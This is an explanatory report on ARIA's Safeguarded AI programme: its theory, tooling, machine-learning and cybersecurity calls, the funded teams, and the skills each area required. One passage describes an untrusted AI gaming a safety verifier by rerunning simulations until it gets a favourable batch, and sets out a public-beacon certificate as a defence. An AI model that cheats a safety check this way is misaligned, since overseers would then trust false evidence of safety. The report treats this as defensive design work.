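ARIA does not appear to have announced the result. However, 15 of the projects were still active in August 2026, eleven months after the last of the first-phase funding was due to end. Most or all of them must have received more time or money, most likely through the second phase. If the second-phase budget were split equally among the 15, each would get about £127,000.

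The seven closed projects may simply have reached the end of their contracts, which came in September 2025 for projects without further funding. ARIA can also end an agreement early for reasons such as the loss of a key person or a serious breach of contract, and it regards failed experiments as a normal part of research. It gives no reason for closing any of the seven, and there is no public evidence that they failed. One of them, Kammar's, led to his 2026 paper with Matija Pretnar on reasoning with symmetry.

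Two of the seven closed projects were in category theory, two in verification, and one each in concurrency, programming languages and learning theory, so ARIA does not seem to have been rejecting one particular skill. Organisations other than universities led three of the closed projects but only one of the 15 active ones. If ARIA had chosen the seven closures at random, they would have included at least three of the four projects led by such organisations about 8% of the time, so this is weak evidence of any preference.

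According to Baez, all but a few theory teams had left the main project by 2025, but leaving it was not the same as having their own projects closed. Fifteen projects were still active a year later, so ARIA was presumably still paying for some of the work these teams were doing independently.

Meanwhile, the purpose of the theory had widened. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said the toolkit should no longer be limited to controlling physical systems, but should also help to verify software and hardware, make systems of many AI agents auditable, and handle more informal knowledge. When Ammann took over in 2026, ARIA said the contracts, funding and objectives of the existing theory and tooling Creators would not change. By May, ARIA considered the whole tooling area, including theory, fully funded. A theorist who wanted to join after that would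 have to be hired by an existing team or find a place in the applications area.

The second phase was also supposed to produce the shared language definition, a dissertation-length reference document for the rest of the programme. ARIA wanted a single Creator to be its lead author. In 2024, ARIA told someone who asked about the role that the best candidate would probably stand out during the first phase. Anyone interested could apply for a first-phase grant by showing that they could coordinate other Creators, lead technical conversations and write reports that would serve as early drafts. The lead author had to understand many people's mathematics and persuade them to change it, which is an unusual combination of skills.

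ARIA does not appear to have named the person it chose. The document may be the 300-page account that Baez says Myers and others were to write by September 2026.

There is no public sign that they met that date. In May 2026, ARIA still said it aimed to deliver the definition, along with a library of results about joining models. In August, it listed the document as an "intended output". In November, it announced eight cybersecurity projects on the programme page but did not mention a finished definition there. An unreleased draft may exist, and the programme has until late 2027 to publish the definition.

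## Which software builders did the tooling call seek and fund?

The tooling teams had to turn the theorists' language into working software, and ARIA planned for them to start in June 2025, fifteen months before the language's definition was due. Owen Lynch, a programmer and category theorist then at the Topos Institute, discussed the size of the job at an early ARIA workshop. In *Formal and Informal Collaboration*, Lynch (2024) estimated that success would take several new fields' worth of mathematics and more than a million lines of code within about three years. Lynch joked that the only ways to manage this were to clone two prolific experts or to get "really good at collaboration".

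In the tooling call, ARIA looked mainly for software development organisations with a record of delivering bespoke products. It wanted strong mathematical skills in teams building the backend, which would store and check models, and strong design skills in teams building the interfaces. ARIA did not expect any applicant to have all the necessary skills, though a single applicant could apply to build everything. It ruled out several popular kinds of AI product, such as industry-specific "wrappers" around a language model, and any AI safety work without formal, quantitative guarantees.

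### From requirements to skills

Each of ARIA's main requirements calls for a different kind of expertise:

| What ARIA wanted | Main skill |
|---|---|
| Version control for world models and specifications | Database theory |
| Encrypted storage and detailed permissions | Cryptographic engineering |
| Type-checking of models and specifications | Compilers and type theory |
| Fast category-theoretic operations | Programming graphics processors (GPUs) |
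| A workspace shared by people and AI assistants | Distributed systems |
| Ways for industry experts to write and audit models | Interaction design |
| A requirements document agreed with the theorists | Interviewing, and enough mathematics to follow the answers |

Git, the usual version control tool for programmers, compares text files line by line, which is risky for a mathematical model. Suppose one modeller deletes a place from a Petri net while another adds an event that takes tokens from it. If the edits are on different lines, Git merges them without reporting a conflict, and the net now refers to a place that does not exist. Ink & Switch, one of the labs that ARIA funded, met the same problem with video games. According to its *Introducing GAIOS*, ordinary version control can break game projects so badly that they no longer open. Database theorists are useful here because they study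 how to state rules such as "every event refers to existing places" and how to enforce them when data changes.

A type-checker can easily reject a connection between gigawatts and doses of a drug. Checking is harder when a type depends on a calculation. If one grid model has 2 external power lines and another has 3, placing them side by side should give a model with 5, so the checker has to work out that "2 + 3 lines" and "5 lines" are the same type. Longer formulas can take a lot of computing, and people who write compilers and proof assistants have experience keeping that manageable.

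ARIA's examples of operations to run on graphics processors were "double colimits" and "double Grothendieck constructions". A colimit joins models along the parts they share. If two grid models have 5 and 4 substations, and 2 of these appear in both, the joined model has 7. With many models, matches can form chains. If substation 3 in one model is substation 8 in a second, which is substation 1 in a third, all three entries describe the same substation. Graphics processors are fast when they can do thousands of small calculations independently, and dividing long chains of matches into such calculations takes skill.

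Colimits also show why ARIA made the requirements document the backend teams' first task. Mathematicians normally define a colimit only up to relabelling, so they treat any two answers with the same structure as equal. Software has to choose a label for each of the 7 substations and keep it, or the version control system would report changes whenever someone rebuilt the model, even if nobody had edited it. The theorists might never think to mention this, so the engineers had to know enough to ask about it.

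For security, ARIA wanted permissions based on capabilities, which are unforgeable digital tokens that each let the holder do one thing, such as read a certain model. ARIA suggested using hardened cryptographic software such as Google's BoringCrypto, which implies that it wanted engineers who could apply established methods correctly rather than researchers who would invent new ones.

The interface teams were to help people state safety specifications, revise them after a counterexample, and check sample runs of a model for anything implausible. One suggested component would let users rearrange string diagrams directly on screen. ARIA planned to judge this work by reviews from the programme's other Creators.

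### The funded teams

In June 2026, ARIA's page of funded projects still described only the theory teams, so the best evidence about the tooling awards is on the recipients' own pages. These list five organisations that worked on the tools, but do not give the size of any award.

Ink & Switch is a research lab known for local-first software, which keeps a copy of the data on each device so people can work offline. The lab announced in *Tenfold* that it had joined the programme for two and a half years. Its director, Peter van Hardenberg, acknowledged that power grids might seem far from the lab's usual "tools for thought". According to the lab's *Collaboration infrastructure for safeguarding AI*, Dalrymple attracted the lab by recognising that people who don't trust their collaborators need version control and a history they can review. Two researchers joined the lab partly to work on the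 programme, including a specialist in the lab's access-control system.

The lab named three partners in its part of the programme, including HASH, a company that builds simulations and databases of connected facts. HASH says it leads the whole interface area, and it also holds an award from the applications area. ARIA reports that, for the applications project, HASH's team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains. Such interviews are useful experience for anyone designing tools for industry experts.

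Another partner, Cyrus Omar's Future of Programming lab at the University of Michigan, develops Hazel, a programming environment that can check and run programs with gaps in them. Hazel suits work with AI agents because it can show them what type of code belongs in a gap. The third partner, the Topos Institute, makes the modelling tool CatColab. Topos's British branch gets most of its funding from ARIA, according to Baez.

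Obsidian Systems, a software company, reports several years of work for the programme. Its *Rigorous engineering for the AI frontier* advertises expertise in type theory, category theory and formal methods, along with experience of delivering finished software. This combination closely matches what ARIA wanted for the backend. The company had also built software infrastructure for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation.

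Only one of the five is a university group, whereas universities lead nearly three-quarters of the theory projects. ARIA also funded a lab abroad, in Michigan.

Some theorists also became builders. Baez understood in late 2025 that Amar Hadzihasanovic, Lynch and two others would write the software for programming with categorical concepts, and that Jade Master would build the coloured Petri nets. Hadzihasanovic, Lynch and Master all trained as mathematicians or theoretical computer scientists, so the division between the theory and tooling areas is a poor guide to who writes the code.

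### Drawing a model in CatColab

Patterson (2024) announced CatColab in October 2024, four months before the tooling call opened, as a way to make modelling languages based on category theory accessible to more people. ARIA cites CatColab in the 2026 thesis, and Ink & Switch has shown it running inside Patchwork, the lab's platform for collaborative software.

A CatColab user first chooses a kind of model, such as the stock-and-flow diagrams that epidemiologists draw, and then adds the stocks and flows. The software checks that the diagram follows the rules for that kind of model, for example that each flow runs from one stock to another. According to MCP Market's *CatColab*, a third-party listing, the software can then turn the diagram into differential equations and simulate them, and several people can edit the same model at once.

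A diagram with an infection rate ten times too high would still pass these checks. Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.6* announced new features and fixes in a pre-1.0 release.

### Storing facts and proofs in Geolog

Geolog is a more ambitious attempt to store models together with the rules they must obey and the facts that follow from them. Several research groups share the project, and Lynch (2026) admitted in *An introduction to the geolog project* that it has "some controversial theses". Ink & Switch lists Geolog among its three main goals for the programme, and Obsidian Systems hosts the code for a prototype.

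A user begins by typing a "theory", which describes a kind of model. The example in Obsidian Systems' *Geolog* is a theory of graphs, with one sort of thing called V, for vertices, and another called E, for edges. A power engineer could instead declare substations and lines, with functions that give the two ends of each line. The engineer might then add two axioms:

- a line from x to y connects x to y;
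- if x is connected to y and y is connected to z, then x is connected to z.

Users then enter a particular grid, such as substations A, B and C with lines from A to B and from B to C. Geolog then uses the "chase", an algorithm from database theory. The chase finds places where an axiom applies but its conclusion is missing, and adds the conclusion. Here it records that A is connected to B and B to C, adds that A is connected to C, and stops because nothing else is missing. Users can save successive versions much as they would in Git, according to Obsidian Systems' *Geolog Project Notes* (2026).

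The chase algorithm doesn't always stop. Given an axiom that every substation has a backup, it may add a backup for substation A, then a backup for that backup, and so on forever. The engineer may have meant only that substations A and B back each other up. Database theorists have found conditions on the axioms that guarantee the algorithm stops, and someone on the team needs to know them.

Storing equalities is another difficulty. A model with 1,000 names for the same thing contains 499,500 pairs of equal names, and storing each pair separately would be wasteful. In their design notes, the developers at Obsidian Systems consider building equality into the storage engine instead. The database would keep a short reference to the rules that prove two terms equal, and apply them again when someone needs the full proof. Designing this requires knowledge of both databases and proof theory, and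 few engineers will have worked with both in one job.

The AI model Claude Opus 4.5 wrote essentially all of the prototype, including its guide. According to the project's status notes at Obsidian Systems, version 0.1.0 had about 30,000 lines of Rust code and passed all 137 of its unit tests. That line count is about 3% of Lynch's million. However, an assessment at Obsidian Systems describes the prototype as a research and teaching tool that is unsuitable for production. Its Petri nets were toy examples and its Lean proofs were unfinished. If AI can write the code, the builders' expertise matters most in choosing the design and checking whether the code is correct. Passing the tests is weak evidence of correctness, since Claude presumably wrote them too.

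### Sharing models safely

Ink & Switch is building GAIOS, a Patchwork-based platform for connecting tools like CatColab. GAIOS gets its version control from Automerge, the lab's software for combining changes people make on separate devices, and its permissions from a system called Keyhive. In an early design, a user opens a "share" menu, invites a colleague and chooses what the colleague may do. Keyhive turns that choice into a capability, which GAIOS checks whenever the colleague's device requests the document.

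Offline work makes it hard to withdraw permission. A person who has lost access could edit an old copy and date the changes to before they lost it. In November 2025, Ink & Switch was still working on how to block these edits and had not yet added end-to-end encryption. Its servers also sometimes failed to respond in time when documents were large or very active, so it was developing a new way to synchronise copies.

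HASH has released Petrinaut, a browser-based editor and simulator for Petri nets. In the Creators' shared code repository, designs for joining two nets and for showing the differences between versions are still marked as in progress. The theory area and the version control requirement were meant to make these operations possible.

### From human experts to fleets of agents

In the 2025 call, ARIA compared the planned backend with Cursor, a code editor in which an AI assistant works alongside a programmer. AI agents would also use the proof checker, but only later. In the May 2026 thesis, after ARIA had moved £18m into tooling, agents became the main users. ARIA argues that existing proof software was designed for people and would not suit many AIs working at once on proofs that might be several orders of magnitude larger than today's.

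Suppose 1,000 agents each propose one proof step per second, and a checker takes a hundredth of a second per step. A checker that handles one step at a time can check only 100 of those 1,000 steps each second, so keeping up would take at least ten checkers running in parallel. A human mathematician wouldn't notice this limit, because they may spend minutes on a single step.

ARIA also wants to store programs, specifications and proofs as structured objects instead of text files. An agent could then, for example, retrieve everything that depends on the severity of a lockdown without reading the whole model. The database would accept a theorem only with a valid proof, and adding a fact would not require rechecking everything. Each agent would work on its own copy, and changes would sync between the copies in the background.

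Separate copies make it harder to keep the whole database valid. Suppose a rule limits the reserve power a grid may promise customers to 100 megawatts, and two agents, working in separate copies, each promise 60 megawatts. Each change is valid alone, but together they break the rule. ARIA wants the software to report which constraint the changes violate when a merge fails, though somebody still has to decide which promise to withdraw. Theorems are easier to merge, because a proof made in one copy is still valid in the other if the definitions are the same.

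The new design favours engineers who have built distributed databases, compilers and proof assistants, and who can make them run fast. ARIA thinks each of these fields is mature and that the hard part is combining them. The new plan for the backend omits hardened cryptography and category theory on graphics processors, which were both explicit requirements in 2025. ARIA now discusses privacy mainly as a sociotechnical problem.

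HASH says its existing database and query software closely matches the new plan. HASH is assessing its own products, but its claim suggests that the redesign helped firms that already built infrastructure for large amounts of connected data.

Interface designers have a different job too. ARIA hopes that a small human team will be able to supervise a much larger fleet of agents, so people won't have time to read most of what the agents produce and will have to concentrate on specifications and assumptions, which no proof can check. A designer might have to make sure a grid engineer notices that the epidemic model counts school closures as a lockdown, even if that definition is one line among a million. The designer therefore has to decide what deserves the engineer's attention, as well as draw a clear diagram.

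### The review after twelve months

ARIA awarded the tooling contracts for their full length, but included a "go/no-go" review after the first twelve months, when it could continue, redirect or close each project. Given a start in early June 2025, the reviews would have fallen in about June 2026.

ARIA planned to assess the backend teams on how thoroughly they had gathered and defined the requirements for implementing the theorists' language, and they did not need working software to pass. Interface teams had to identify, design and test a small set of interfaces. The backend test was awkward because the theorists were still defining their language when the test fell due. ARIA had warned applicants that some requirements would become clear only as the work went on.

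ARIA does not appear to have announced the results of the reviews. It said the tooling contracts would not change when Ammann took over, but that was before the reviews were due, so it does not show that every team passed. At least some of the work appears to have continued, since Ink & Switch (2026) began publishing a notebook of the programme's work in September, three months after the planned review date.

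A team that passed might still not finish its work. Ink & Switch expects that the programme will probably miss some of its goals, but that parts such as Geolog and GAIOS will still be useful as open-source software. The lab also needed more working capital than it had, so Manifund, a charitable funding platform, agreed to give it a two-year, interest-free loan. On the original timetable, the backend contracts end in about September 2027 and the interface contracts in about December, as the programme closes.

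## Which machine-learning skills did it seek, and why did it stop?

The tooling teams were building software for AI systems to use, and ARIA wanted the machine-learning area to train those systems. ARIA planned to give £18m, the programme's largest award, to one organisation, which would start work in early 2026. The organisation would copy an existing frontier model several times and train each copy for a different job.

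ARIA set four objectives for this work in its April 2025 call. It did not say what experience each required, so the last column of the table is an inference from the methods it suggested.

| Objective | What goes in | What comes out | Experience needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| World modelling | Papers, spreadsheets, drawings, sensor data, experts' answers | Proposed changes to a world model or specification | Fine-tuning language models, Bayesian statistics, scientific modelling |
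| Coherent reasoning | A world model and a question about it | A probability that agrees with the answers to related questions | Probabilistic machine learning, search algorithms |
| Safety verification | A world model, a specification and a proposed action | A limit on the chance of harm, and a decision to accept or reject | Automated reasoning, statistics |
| Policy training | A world model, a specification, a task and a verifier | A controller and a safer backup | Reinforcement learning, control engineering |

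In 2024, Dalrymple thought separate teams could do most of the machine-learning tasks independently. By April 2025, ARIA considered the four objectives interdependent and warned applicants not to tackle them in isolation or one after another. The winner therefore needed all of this experience at once, or a way to hire people who had it.

### Turning papers and data into world models

The world-modelling AI would translate between ordinary language and the theorists' formal language. Suppose a paper reports that full lockdowns cut electricity demand by between 12% and 18%. The AI might propose the formula D = (1 − aL)D₀ for the grid model, with a between 0.12 and 0.18, and attach the passage that supports the range. A grid engineer could ask why the range excludes 20%, and the AI would have to defend the range or widen it. In its revised thesis, ARIA compared such exchanges to code review,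 in which programmers comment on one another's changes before accepting them.

ARIA also wanted AI that could read measurements from engineering drawings and pictures of charts, correct implausible data, and update a model as readings arrived from a working system. The most ambitious task was to propose models from data alone. Several models may fit the same data, so ARIA had in mind a probability distribution over models instead of a single model.

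People who fine-tune language models could do only part of this. The team would also have needed statisticians to judge whether a range of 12% to 18% reflects the evidence, and scientists who can recognise a model that fits the data for the wrong reason. Training examples were scarce too, because hardly anyone had written in the theorists' language. Its full definition was due in September 2026, about nine months after the machine-learning team was to start, so the team would have had to write its own examples in a language that was still changing.

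### Answers that agree with one another

A world model helps with safety only if somebody can work out what it implies. A formula gives the chance of failure for the stress level, which rises with probability p and otherwise falls. But exact calculation may be impractical for a large world model, so ARIA suggested approximating the answers with neural networks.

One such method is amortised inference. The team trains a network on many simulated cases and can then use it to answer a new question almost immediately. The method is called "amortised" because the computation used in training is spread over all the later questions.

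A network like this can give inconsistent outputs. With p = 0.3, the chance of failure from level 2 must equal 0.3 times the chance from level 3 plus 0.7 times the chance from level 1. Suppose the network outputs 0.001 for levels 1 and 2, and 0.01 for level 3. Each output looks plausible, but the rule gives 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.001 = 0.0037 for level 2, nearly four times the network's output. A team can count every violation of the rule as an error during training. The team also has to fix the outputs at levels 0 and 10, because a network that outputs 0.5 for every level satisfies the rule too.

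ARIA also suggested letting a network guide an exact search through a very large number of possibilities. If a computer can quickly check any solution the search finds, bad guidance wastes time but does not produce a wrong solution. Both methods require researchers in probabilistic machine learning and algorithms, who may have no experience training chatbots.

### Deciding whether an action is safe

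The verifier would reject a proposed action if the chance of harm might exceed the limit in the specification. In the 2024 thesis, ARIA expected an AI to search for a proof certificate. It was unsure that this would work, so in the revised thesis ARIA also accepted weaker evidence. The acceptable standards, from weakest to strongest, were:

- estimates that approach the right answer as computing power increases, combined with a search for the worst case;
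- estimates with a known margin of error after a practical amount of computing;
- a proven upper limit on the chance of harm, with a certificate.

Under the weakest standard, nobody knows how far off the current estimate is. A known margin of error solves that problem but can take many simulations to achieve when harm is rare. By a standard formula, about 18,500 independent simulations are enough to estimate any probability to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. That margin is too wide to check a limit of one in a thousand, and the formula requires a hundred times as many simulations for a margin ten times smaller.

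An untrusted AI could also cheat at sampling by rerunning its simulations until they gave the result it needed. Suppose a system fails one time in a hundred, and the AI has to submit 500 simulations as evidence. Only about one batch in 150 would have no failures, but an AI that chose its own random numbers could keep generating batches until it got one. To prevent this, ARIA considered a kind of certificate that would record every step of the calculation and take its random numbers from a public beacon, a source the AI cannot control. A checker would confirm that the numbers came from the beacon and that the AI had followed the algorithm. Designing such a certificate takes some knowledge of cryptography as well as machine learning.

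### Training a controller and its backup

Policy training would produce the controller itself, along with a more cautious backup. One design that ARIA cited in 2024 has a verifier that runs in real time. On a power grid, each step would work like this:

1. The main controller proposes an action, such as switching off a spare gas plant to save money.
2. The verifier checks whether the backup would still be very likely to bring the grid to a safe state after that action.
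3. If the check succeeds, the system carries out the action. If it fails or runs out of time, the backup takes over.

The backup should be able to cope when it takes over, because the verifier confirmed this before allowing the previous action. However, small risks add up over many checks. If each check allows a one-in-a-million chance that the backup fails, and the system acts once a second, the chance of failure over a whole day is only guaranteed to be below about 9%. ARIA asked for guarantees over a limited period, and engineers would have to choose that period and the risk per step together.

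The verifier can also help train the controller. In shielding, the controller never tries actions that the verifier would reject, which makes training more efficient. When the verifier finds a situation where the controller breaks the specification, the team can add it to the training data. The team would need reinforcement-learning researchers for this, and engineers to make the verifier fast enough for real equipment.

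### The conditions on the £18m

ARIA wanted more than technical skill because it thought success could be dangerous. A method for making AI meet any specification would also make it meet a harmful one. In the 2024 thesis, ARIA expected the machine-learning work, if successful, to reduce accidents but also to make AI substantially easier to misuse.

In the June 2025 call for the main award, ARIA therefore required a UK-based non-profit with strong cybersecurity and a diverse board whose sole mission was to make sure that decisions about the technology served humanity. For-profit companies and universities could not host the work themselves, because ARIA did not expect them to meet its standards of governance and security. They could instead set up an affiliated non-profit with its own board and legal structure, and ARIA gave the Francis Crick Institute and the Alan Turing Institute as examples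 for universities. Companies and universities employ most machine-learning researchers, so a typical candidate would have had to leave their employer or persuade it to set up such a non-profit.

Applicants also needed conditional promises from other funders of at least £3.6m, equal to a fifth of ARIA's award. If they had no full-time chief executive, they had to explain how they would recruit one. ARIA asked for a plan to hire top researchers and engineers, ideally with letters from people who had agreed to join if the bid succeeded. It also asked about the long-term business model, cooperation with foreign institutes, and how to stop a restructuring or spin-off from separating the technology from the mission. ARIA allowed up to 40 pages for the organisational questions and 10 for the technical ones.

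Secrecy would have made recruitment even harder, because an academic who joined might have had little to publish for two years. ARIA expected the theorists to publish openly, but under its *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest*, the machine-learning staff would work in a secure environment and avoid leaking most of their specific ideas for algorithms. They would probably keep most patentable inventions as trade secrets.

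### Yoshua Bengio and the first teams

Few existing groups could have met all these conditions, and ARIA tried to help new ones form. It invited individuals as well as organisations to express interest in technical, executive or advisory roles, and offered to make introductions. It then set aside £1m for a planning phase. Up to five teams, each with the equivalent of one or two full-time people, would spend three and a half months writing full proposals. The money could also pay for legal and accounting advice on setting up an organisation.

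Bengio, as the area's Scientific Director, was to advise the teams. Under the April call, ARIA offered each funded team at least two meetings of about 90 minutes with him and Dalrymple. Teams that missed the deadline could still apply until mid-August for a meeting, but not for funding. Bengio could therefore influence the research plans while applicants were writing them, but ARIA's rules left the selection to the Programme Director.

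In June 2025, ARIA said it had funded "a handful of teams" in the planning phase. A third-party website names three: Recursive Safeguarding, Conjecture and the Manufacturing Technology Centre. The first is the easiest to confirm, because ARIA's register of awards (ARIA, 2025) lists a three-month grant of £106,750 to Recursive Safeguarding Ltd, dated 18 July 2025. The entry gives the programme but not the area, though the grant's date and length fit the planning phase.

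Recursive Safeguarding's reported members include Younesse Kaddar and Sam Staton. With two colleagues, they had written a paper on Bayesian programming that ARIA cited in the 2024 thesis, and their experience suits the coherent-reasoning objective particularly well. Staton also leads one of the theory projects, so the theory and machine-learning areas were drawing on some of the same people.

The awards to the other two are less certain. Conjecture is a London AI safety startup. According to Longterm Wiki's *Research Publications*, it mainly researches "cognitive emulation", an approach to building AI systems whose capabilities are limited and whose reasoning people can understand and control. The Manufacturing Technology Centre is an industrial research organisation in Coventry, so it would have known more about factories than about frontier AI. If the website is right, ARIA was willing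 to start with teams that each had only part of the expertise and see whether they could find the rest.

### How the area ended

Applications for the £18m were due by 1 October 2025, and interviews were planned for November. Around the October deadline, Dalrymple told Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably choose nobody. The technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realised this was possible, but he quickly agreed, and Ilan Gur, then the chief executive, approved the decision on a call. This account comes from an interview with Dalrymple that ARIA published on 28 November.

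Dalrymple's main reason was the speed of AI progress. Over the previous year, every frontier model had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, showed the same trend. He expected general models to acquire many of the necessary capabilities soon, which made a dedicated team much less valuable. METR's measurements cover the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, but not world modelling or limits on the chance of harm, so Dalrymple was forecasting that the progress would carry over to those areas.

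Dalrymple also thought that broadening the toolkit would achieve more than building specialised AI systems to use it. Frontier AI companies want difficult new tasks for training their models, and he planned to give them the tools along with worked examples, such as a verified firewall. A model can pass a coding test with a program that works only in the tested cases, whereas a proof has to cover every case. The plan depends on the companies choosing to use these tasks, which would train their models to work with ARIA's tools at the companies' own expense.

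ARIA might have been able to test Dalrymple's forecast using applicants' answers to its June call. It had told them to measure how well off-the-shelf tools performed on each objective, and to predict the effects of their own work and of general AI progress over two years. ARIA does not appear to have published any of these answers.

The £18m was a large addition to the funding for tooling. ARIA's register lists its contracts with Obsidian Systems and Ink & Switch at about £4.0m and £3.2m. But the cancellation also removed the machine-learning organisation that was due to take over maintenance of the tools' code in August or September 2027. In the May 2026 thesis, ARIA was still working out how to maintain the open-source tools after the programme ends.

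By then, the case for a secure, separate organisation had weakened too. ARIA no longer expected countries to agree in time on using gatekeepers. It had also hoped that the most dangerous AI might stay out of public hands, but wrote in early 2026 that events had disproved this. But it gave these as reasons for changing other parts of the programme, not for cancelling the machine-learning area.

### Was there a shortage of applicants?

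ARIA's account does not mention a shortage. In its 2024 thesis, ARIA listed only three unresolved questions, one of which was whether it would attract strong enough participants for this area from the UK or abroad. But ARIA wrote this before recruiting anyone, so it shows that ARIA was worried about a shortage, not that one occurred.

The April 2025 call is no better evidence of weak applications. ARIA reserved the right to fund nobody and gave latecomers a way to get advice, but both rules were in the call when it opened, so they can't have been a response to the applications it received. ARIA then found a handful of teams it considered worth funding.

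Dalrymple said he expected to choose nobody because he saw little value in having a dedicated team. If he said this before 1 October, he may not have read the full proposals. The quality of the teams may still have influenced him, since he had probably met some of the planning-phase teams by then, and an outstanding one might have persuaded him to continue. The two explanations can also overlap, because a funder who sees less value in a project will demand more from the people who run it. Without the number of applications or the reviewers' scores, nobody outside ARIA can tell how much the quality of the teams mattered.

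Even if very few applied, that would be weak evidence of how many people had the technical skills, because an excellent research group could not have qualified if it lacked £3.6m or wanted to stay in its university.

### The case for specialised world models

HASH, the company that leads the interface area, accepts that frontier models no longer need special training to use the toolkit. But in May 2026, HASH wrote that the question of world modelling by machine learning "still matters" and that the company was continuing to invest in it. It was also recruiting researchers in graph machine learning, reinforcement learning and formal verification, skills close to those the cancelled area needed.

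HASH is developing neural networks that learn from graphs, where the points might be factories and warehouses and the links shipments. One of its methods, the joint-embedding predictive architecture, trains a network to predict a compact summary of missing information instead of every detail. With enough records, such a network might learn that delays at one supplier tend to come before shortages elsewhere, even if no employee had noticed the pattern.

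*What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) describes world models as a way to give AI systems an internal representation of the world. ARIA wanted a different kind of world model, an explicit one that people could audit. A summary made up of thousands of numbers may predict shortages well without letting an engineer see why. Somebody would have to turn it into an explicit model, or limit its possible errors, before a proof could rely on it. In an interview with ARIA (2026), HASH's leaders said it can take a while to discover that two people mean completely different things by "model".

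By late 2026, general models were writing large formal proofs that proof checkers accepted, which bore out Dalrymple's forecast for proof search. In May that year, ARIA had cited a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a job estimated to take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks. There is little need for an £18m project to teach models this capable to search for proofs. They can probably also write a Petri net from a description, or the code to train a controller.

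World modelling is harder to judge. A proof checker immediately rejects a wrong proof, but no program can check an AI's estimate that a lockdown will cut demand by 22% rather than 15%. The facts about a particular supply chain may exist only in a company's records and its employees' memories, which is why HASH conducted its interviews. A better general model can speed up the interviews and the analysis, but it cannot supply records that nobody kept. In the 2026 thesis, ARIA still wants tools for drawing out knowledge that is unspoken, incomplete or divided among several people, and has given this task to interface designers.

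A specialised network is most likely to help where a company has plenty of data but no expert can explain it. HASH would benefit commercially if such cases were common. Researchers could test its view by giving its network and a general model the same company's records and comparing their predictions. The general model should be allowed to train its own network, since by late 2026 an AI agent could do much of that work. If the general model did as well as HASH's network, specialised world models would still be useful, but companies would need fewer specialists to build them.

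## What expertise did the 2026 cybersecurity call add?

In May 2026, ARIA opened a call to find out how much secure software a few people could build with general AI models. Each "blue team", typically two to four people, writes software that attackers would like to break. It also specifies what the software must and must not do, and produces a machine-checked proof that the software complies. One "red team" then attacks the work of every blue team. ARIA will not appoint the same organisation to both roles.

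The teams work in eight-week cycles. A blue team builds and proves for six weeks, while the red team can watch. In the seventh week the red team attacks, then reports everything it tried and how to reproduce any break-in. The blue team spends the eighth week studying the report and agreeing a new target with ARIA. Because AI was improving quickly, ARIA did not want to fix the later targets in advance. Applicants had to describe their first target precisely but only indicate what they might attempt afterwards.

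A team that started on 1 September 2026 has 65 weeks until the projects end in November 2027, enough for seven or eight cycles. ARIA expected each team to budget up to £200,000 per cycle for computing, so seven cycles could cost £1.4m, about half of a typical award. The average first-phase theory grant was about £160,000, which might not have covered computing for one cycle.

### What a blue team has to know

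ARIA wanted each team to combine security and systems engineering with formal methods and the skilled use of AI. One of its example targets shows why security knowledge matters even when there is a proof.

WireGuard is a widely used protocol for encrypted connections between computers. A company with many devices also needs a "control plane", software that determines which devices may connect and sends them the keys and addresses they need. For example, an electricity company might let a contractor's laptop reach a substation's control computer until Friday. The blue team would have to prove that the control plane never helps a device reach a machine that company policy puts off limits, however often the company adds devices, changes keys or withdraws access.

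The proof depends on a threat model, a statement of what an attacker can do. A team that assumes attackers can only tamper with network traffic may overlook a thief who steals the contractor's laptop on Saturday. The laptop still holds Friday's keys, which the substation may accept until its new configuration arrives. A valid proof that the control plane's own records were correct on Saturday would not stop the thief. ARIA includes such stale access in its threat model. Someone who has investigated real break-ins is more likely to think of it than someone who has only written proofs.

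The team also has to decide what the proof will cover. The trusted computing base is everything that the team has not proved correct but that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. In the WireGuard example, it includes the encrypted connection and the system that issues identities to devices. An attacker who obtains a false identity can get in even if the proof is correct.

ARIA gave six example targets, which leave different things outside the proof:

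| Example target | What the team would prove | What the proof leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| WireGuard control plane | Only authorised devices can find and reach each machine | The encrypted connection, the issuing of identities |
| SSH server (remote login) | No network input can corrupt memory or bypass login | Cryptographic building blocks, the operating system's kernel |
| TLS 1.3 server (secure web connections) | Attackers cannot weaken the encryption or fake a login | Cryptographic building blocks, certificate checks, hardware |
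| Output control for AI | Every output passes through every required check | Whether each check makes the right decision |
| Proof-checking kernel | It accepts only theorems that follow from the axioms | The AI and other software that write the proofs |
| Runtime for AI agents | An agent can use only the permissions it holds | Whether the agent behaves well |

Each target needs its own specialist knowledge. People working on SSH have to understand what happens when the operating system interrupts the server halfway through a login, and people working on the runtime for AI agents have to know how permissions pass from one program to another.

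The work also called for specialists in semantics and compilers, because ARIA asked applicants which form of the program they would prove things about. Programmers write source code, and a compiler translates it into the machine code that a processor runs. A faulty compiler can turn correct source code into a vulnerable program. A team can avoid trusting the compiler by proving facts about the machine code, but then it needs an exact mathematical description of the processor. Often the processor's only specification is hundreds of pages of prose, and ARIA notes that people discover its ambiguities when two implementations disagree.

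ARIA considered proposals unlikely to be competitive unless they made AI central. It wanted concrete evidence that a team already relied on AI for tasks such as writing specifications, code or proofs. It also expected a plausible plan for getting the software into use, and ruled out projects that aimed only at a research prototype.

### Attacking software that comes with a proof

The red team needs an unusual mix of skills. Penetration testers ordinarily look for programming mistakes, but a proof may have ruled out most of those. The testers then have to look for missing requirements, false assumptions in the trusted computing base or installation mistakes. They need to read a formal specification closely enough to notice what it omits, and know how to exploit the omission.

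ARIA ruled out penetration-testing firms that had no real engagement with formal methods. It wanted one partner that could attack network software, kernels, compilers, AI infrastructure and cryptographic libraries, whichever proof tools the blue teams had used. The partner would get £2m to £3m and would have to keep information from one blue team separate from its work on the others.

The attacks are useful because a blue team cannot easily find its own blind spots. But one week is short, and a failed attack is only weak evidence of security. ARIA asked red-team applicants to be honest about what their evaluations could show.

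### The theory call and the cybersecurity call compared

| Skill | Theory call, 2024 | Cybersecurity call, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category theory | Seven of eleven themes | Not requested | Gone |
| Imprecise probability | One of the themes | Not requested | Gone |
| Semantics | Central | One of several useful specialisms | Stayed |
| Machine-checked proof | Optional | Compulsory | Stayed, with higher demands |
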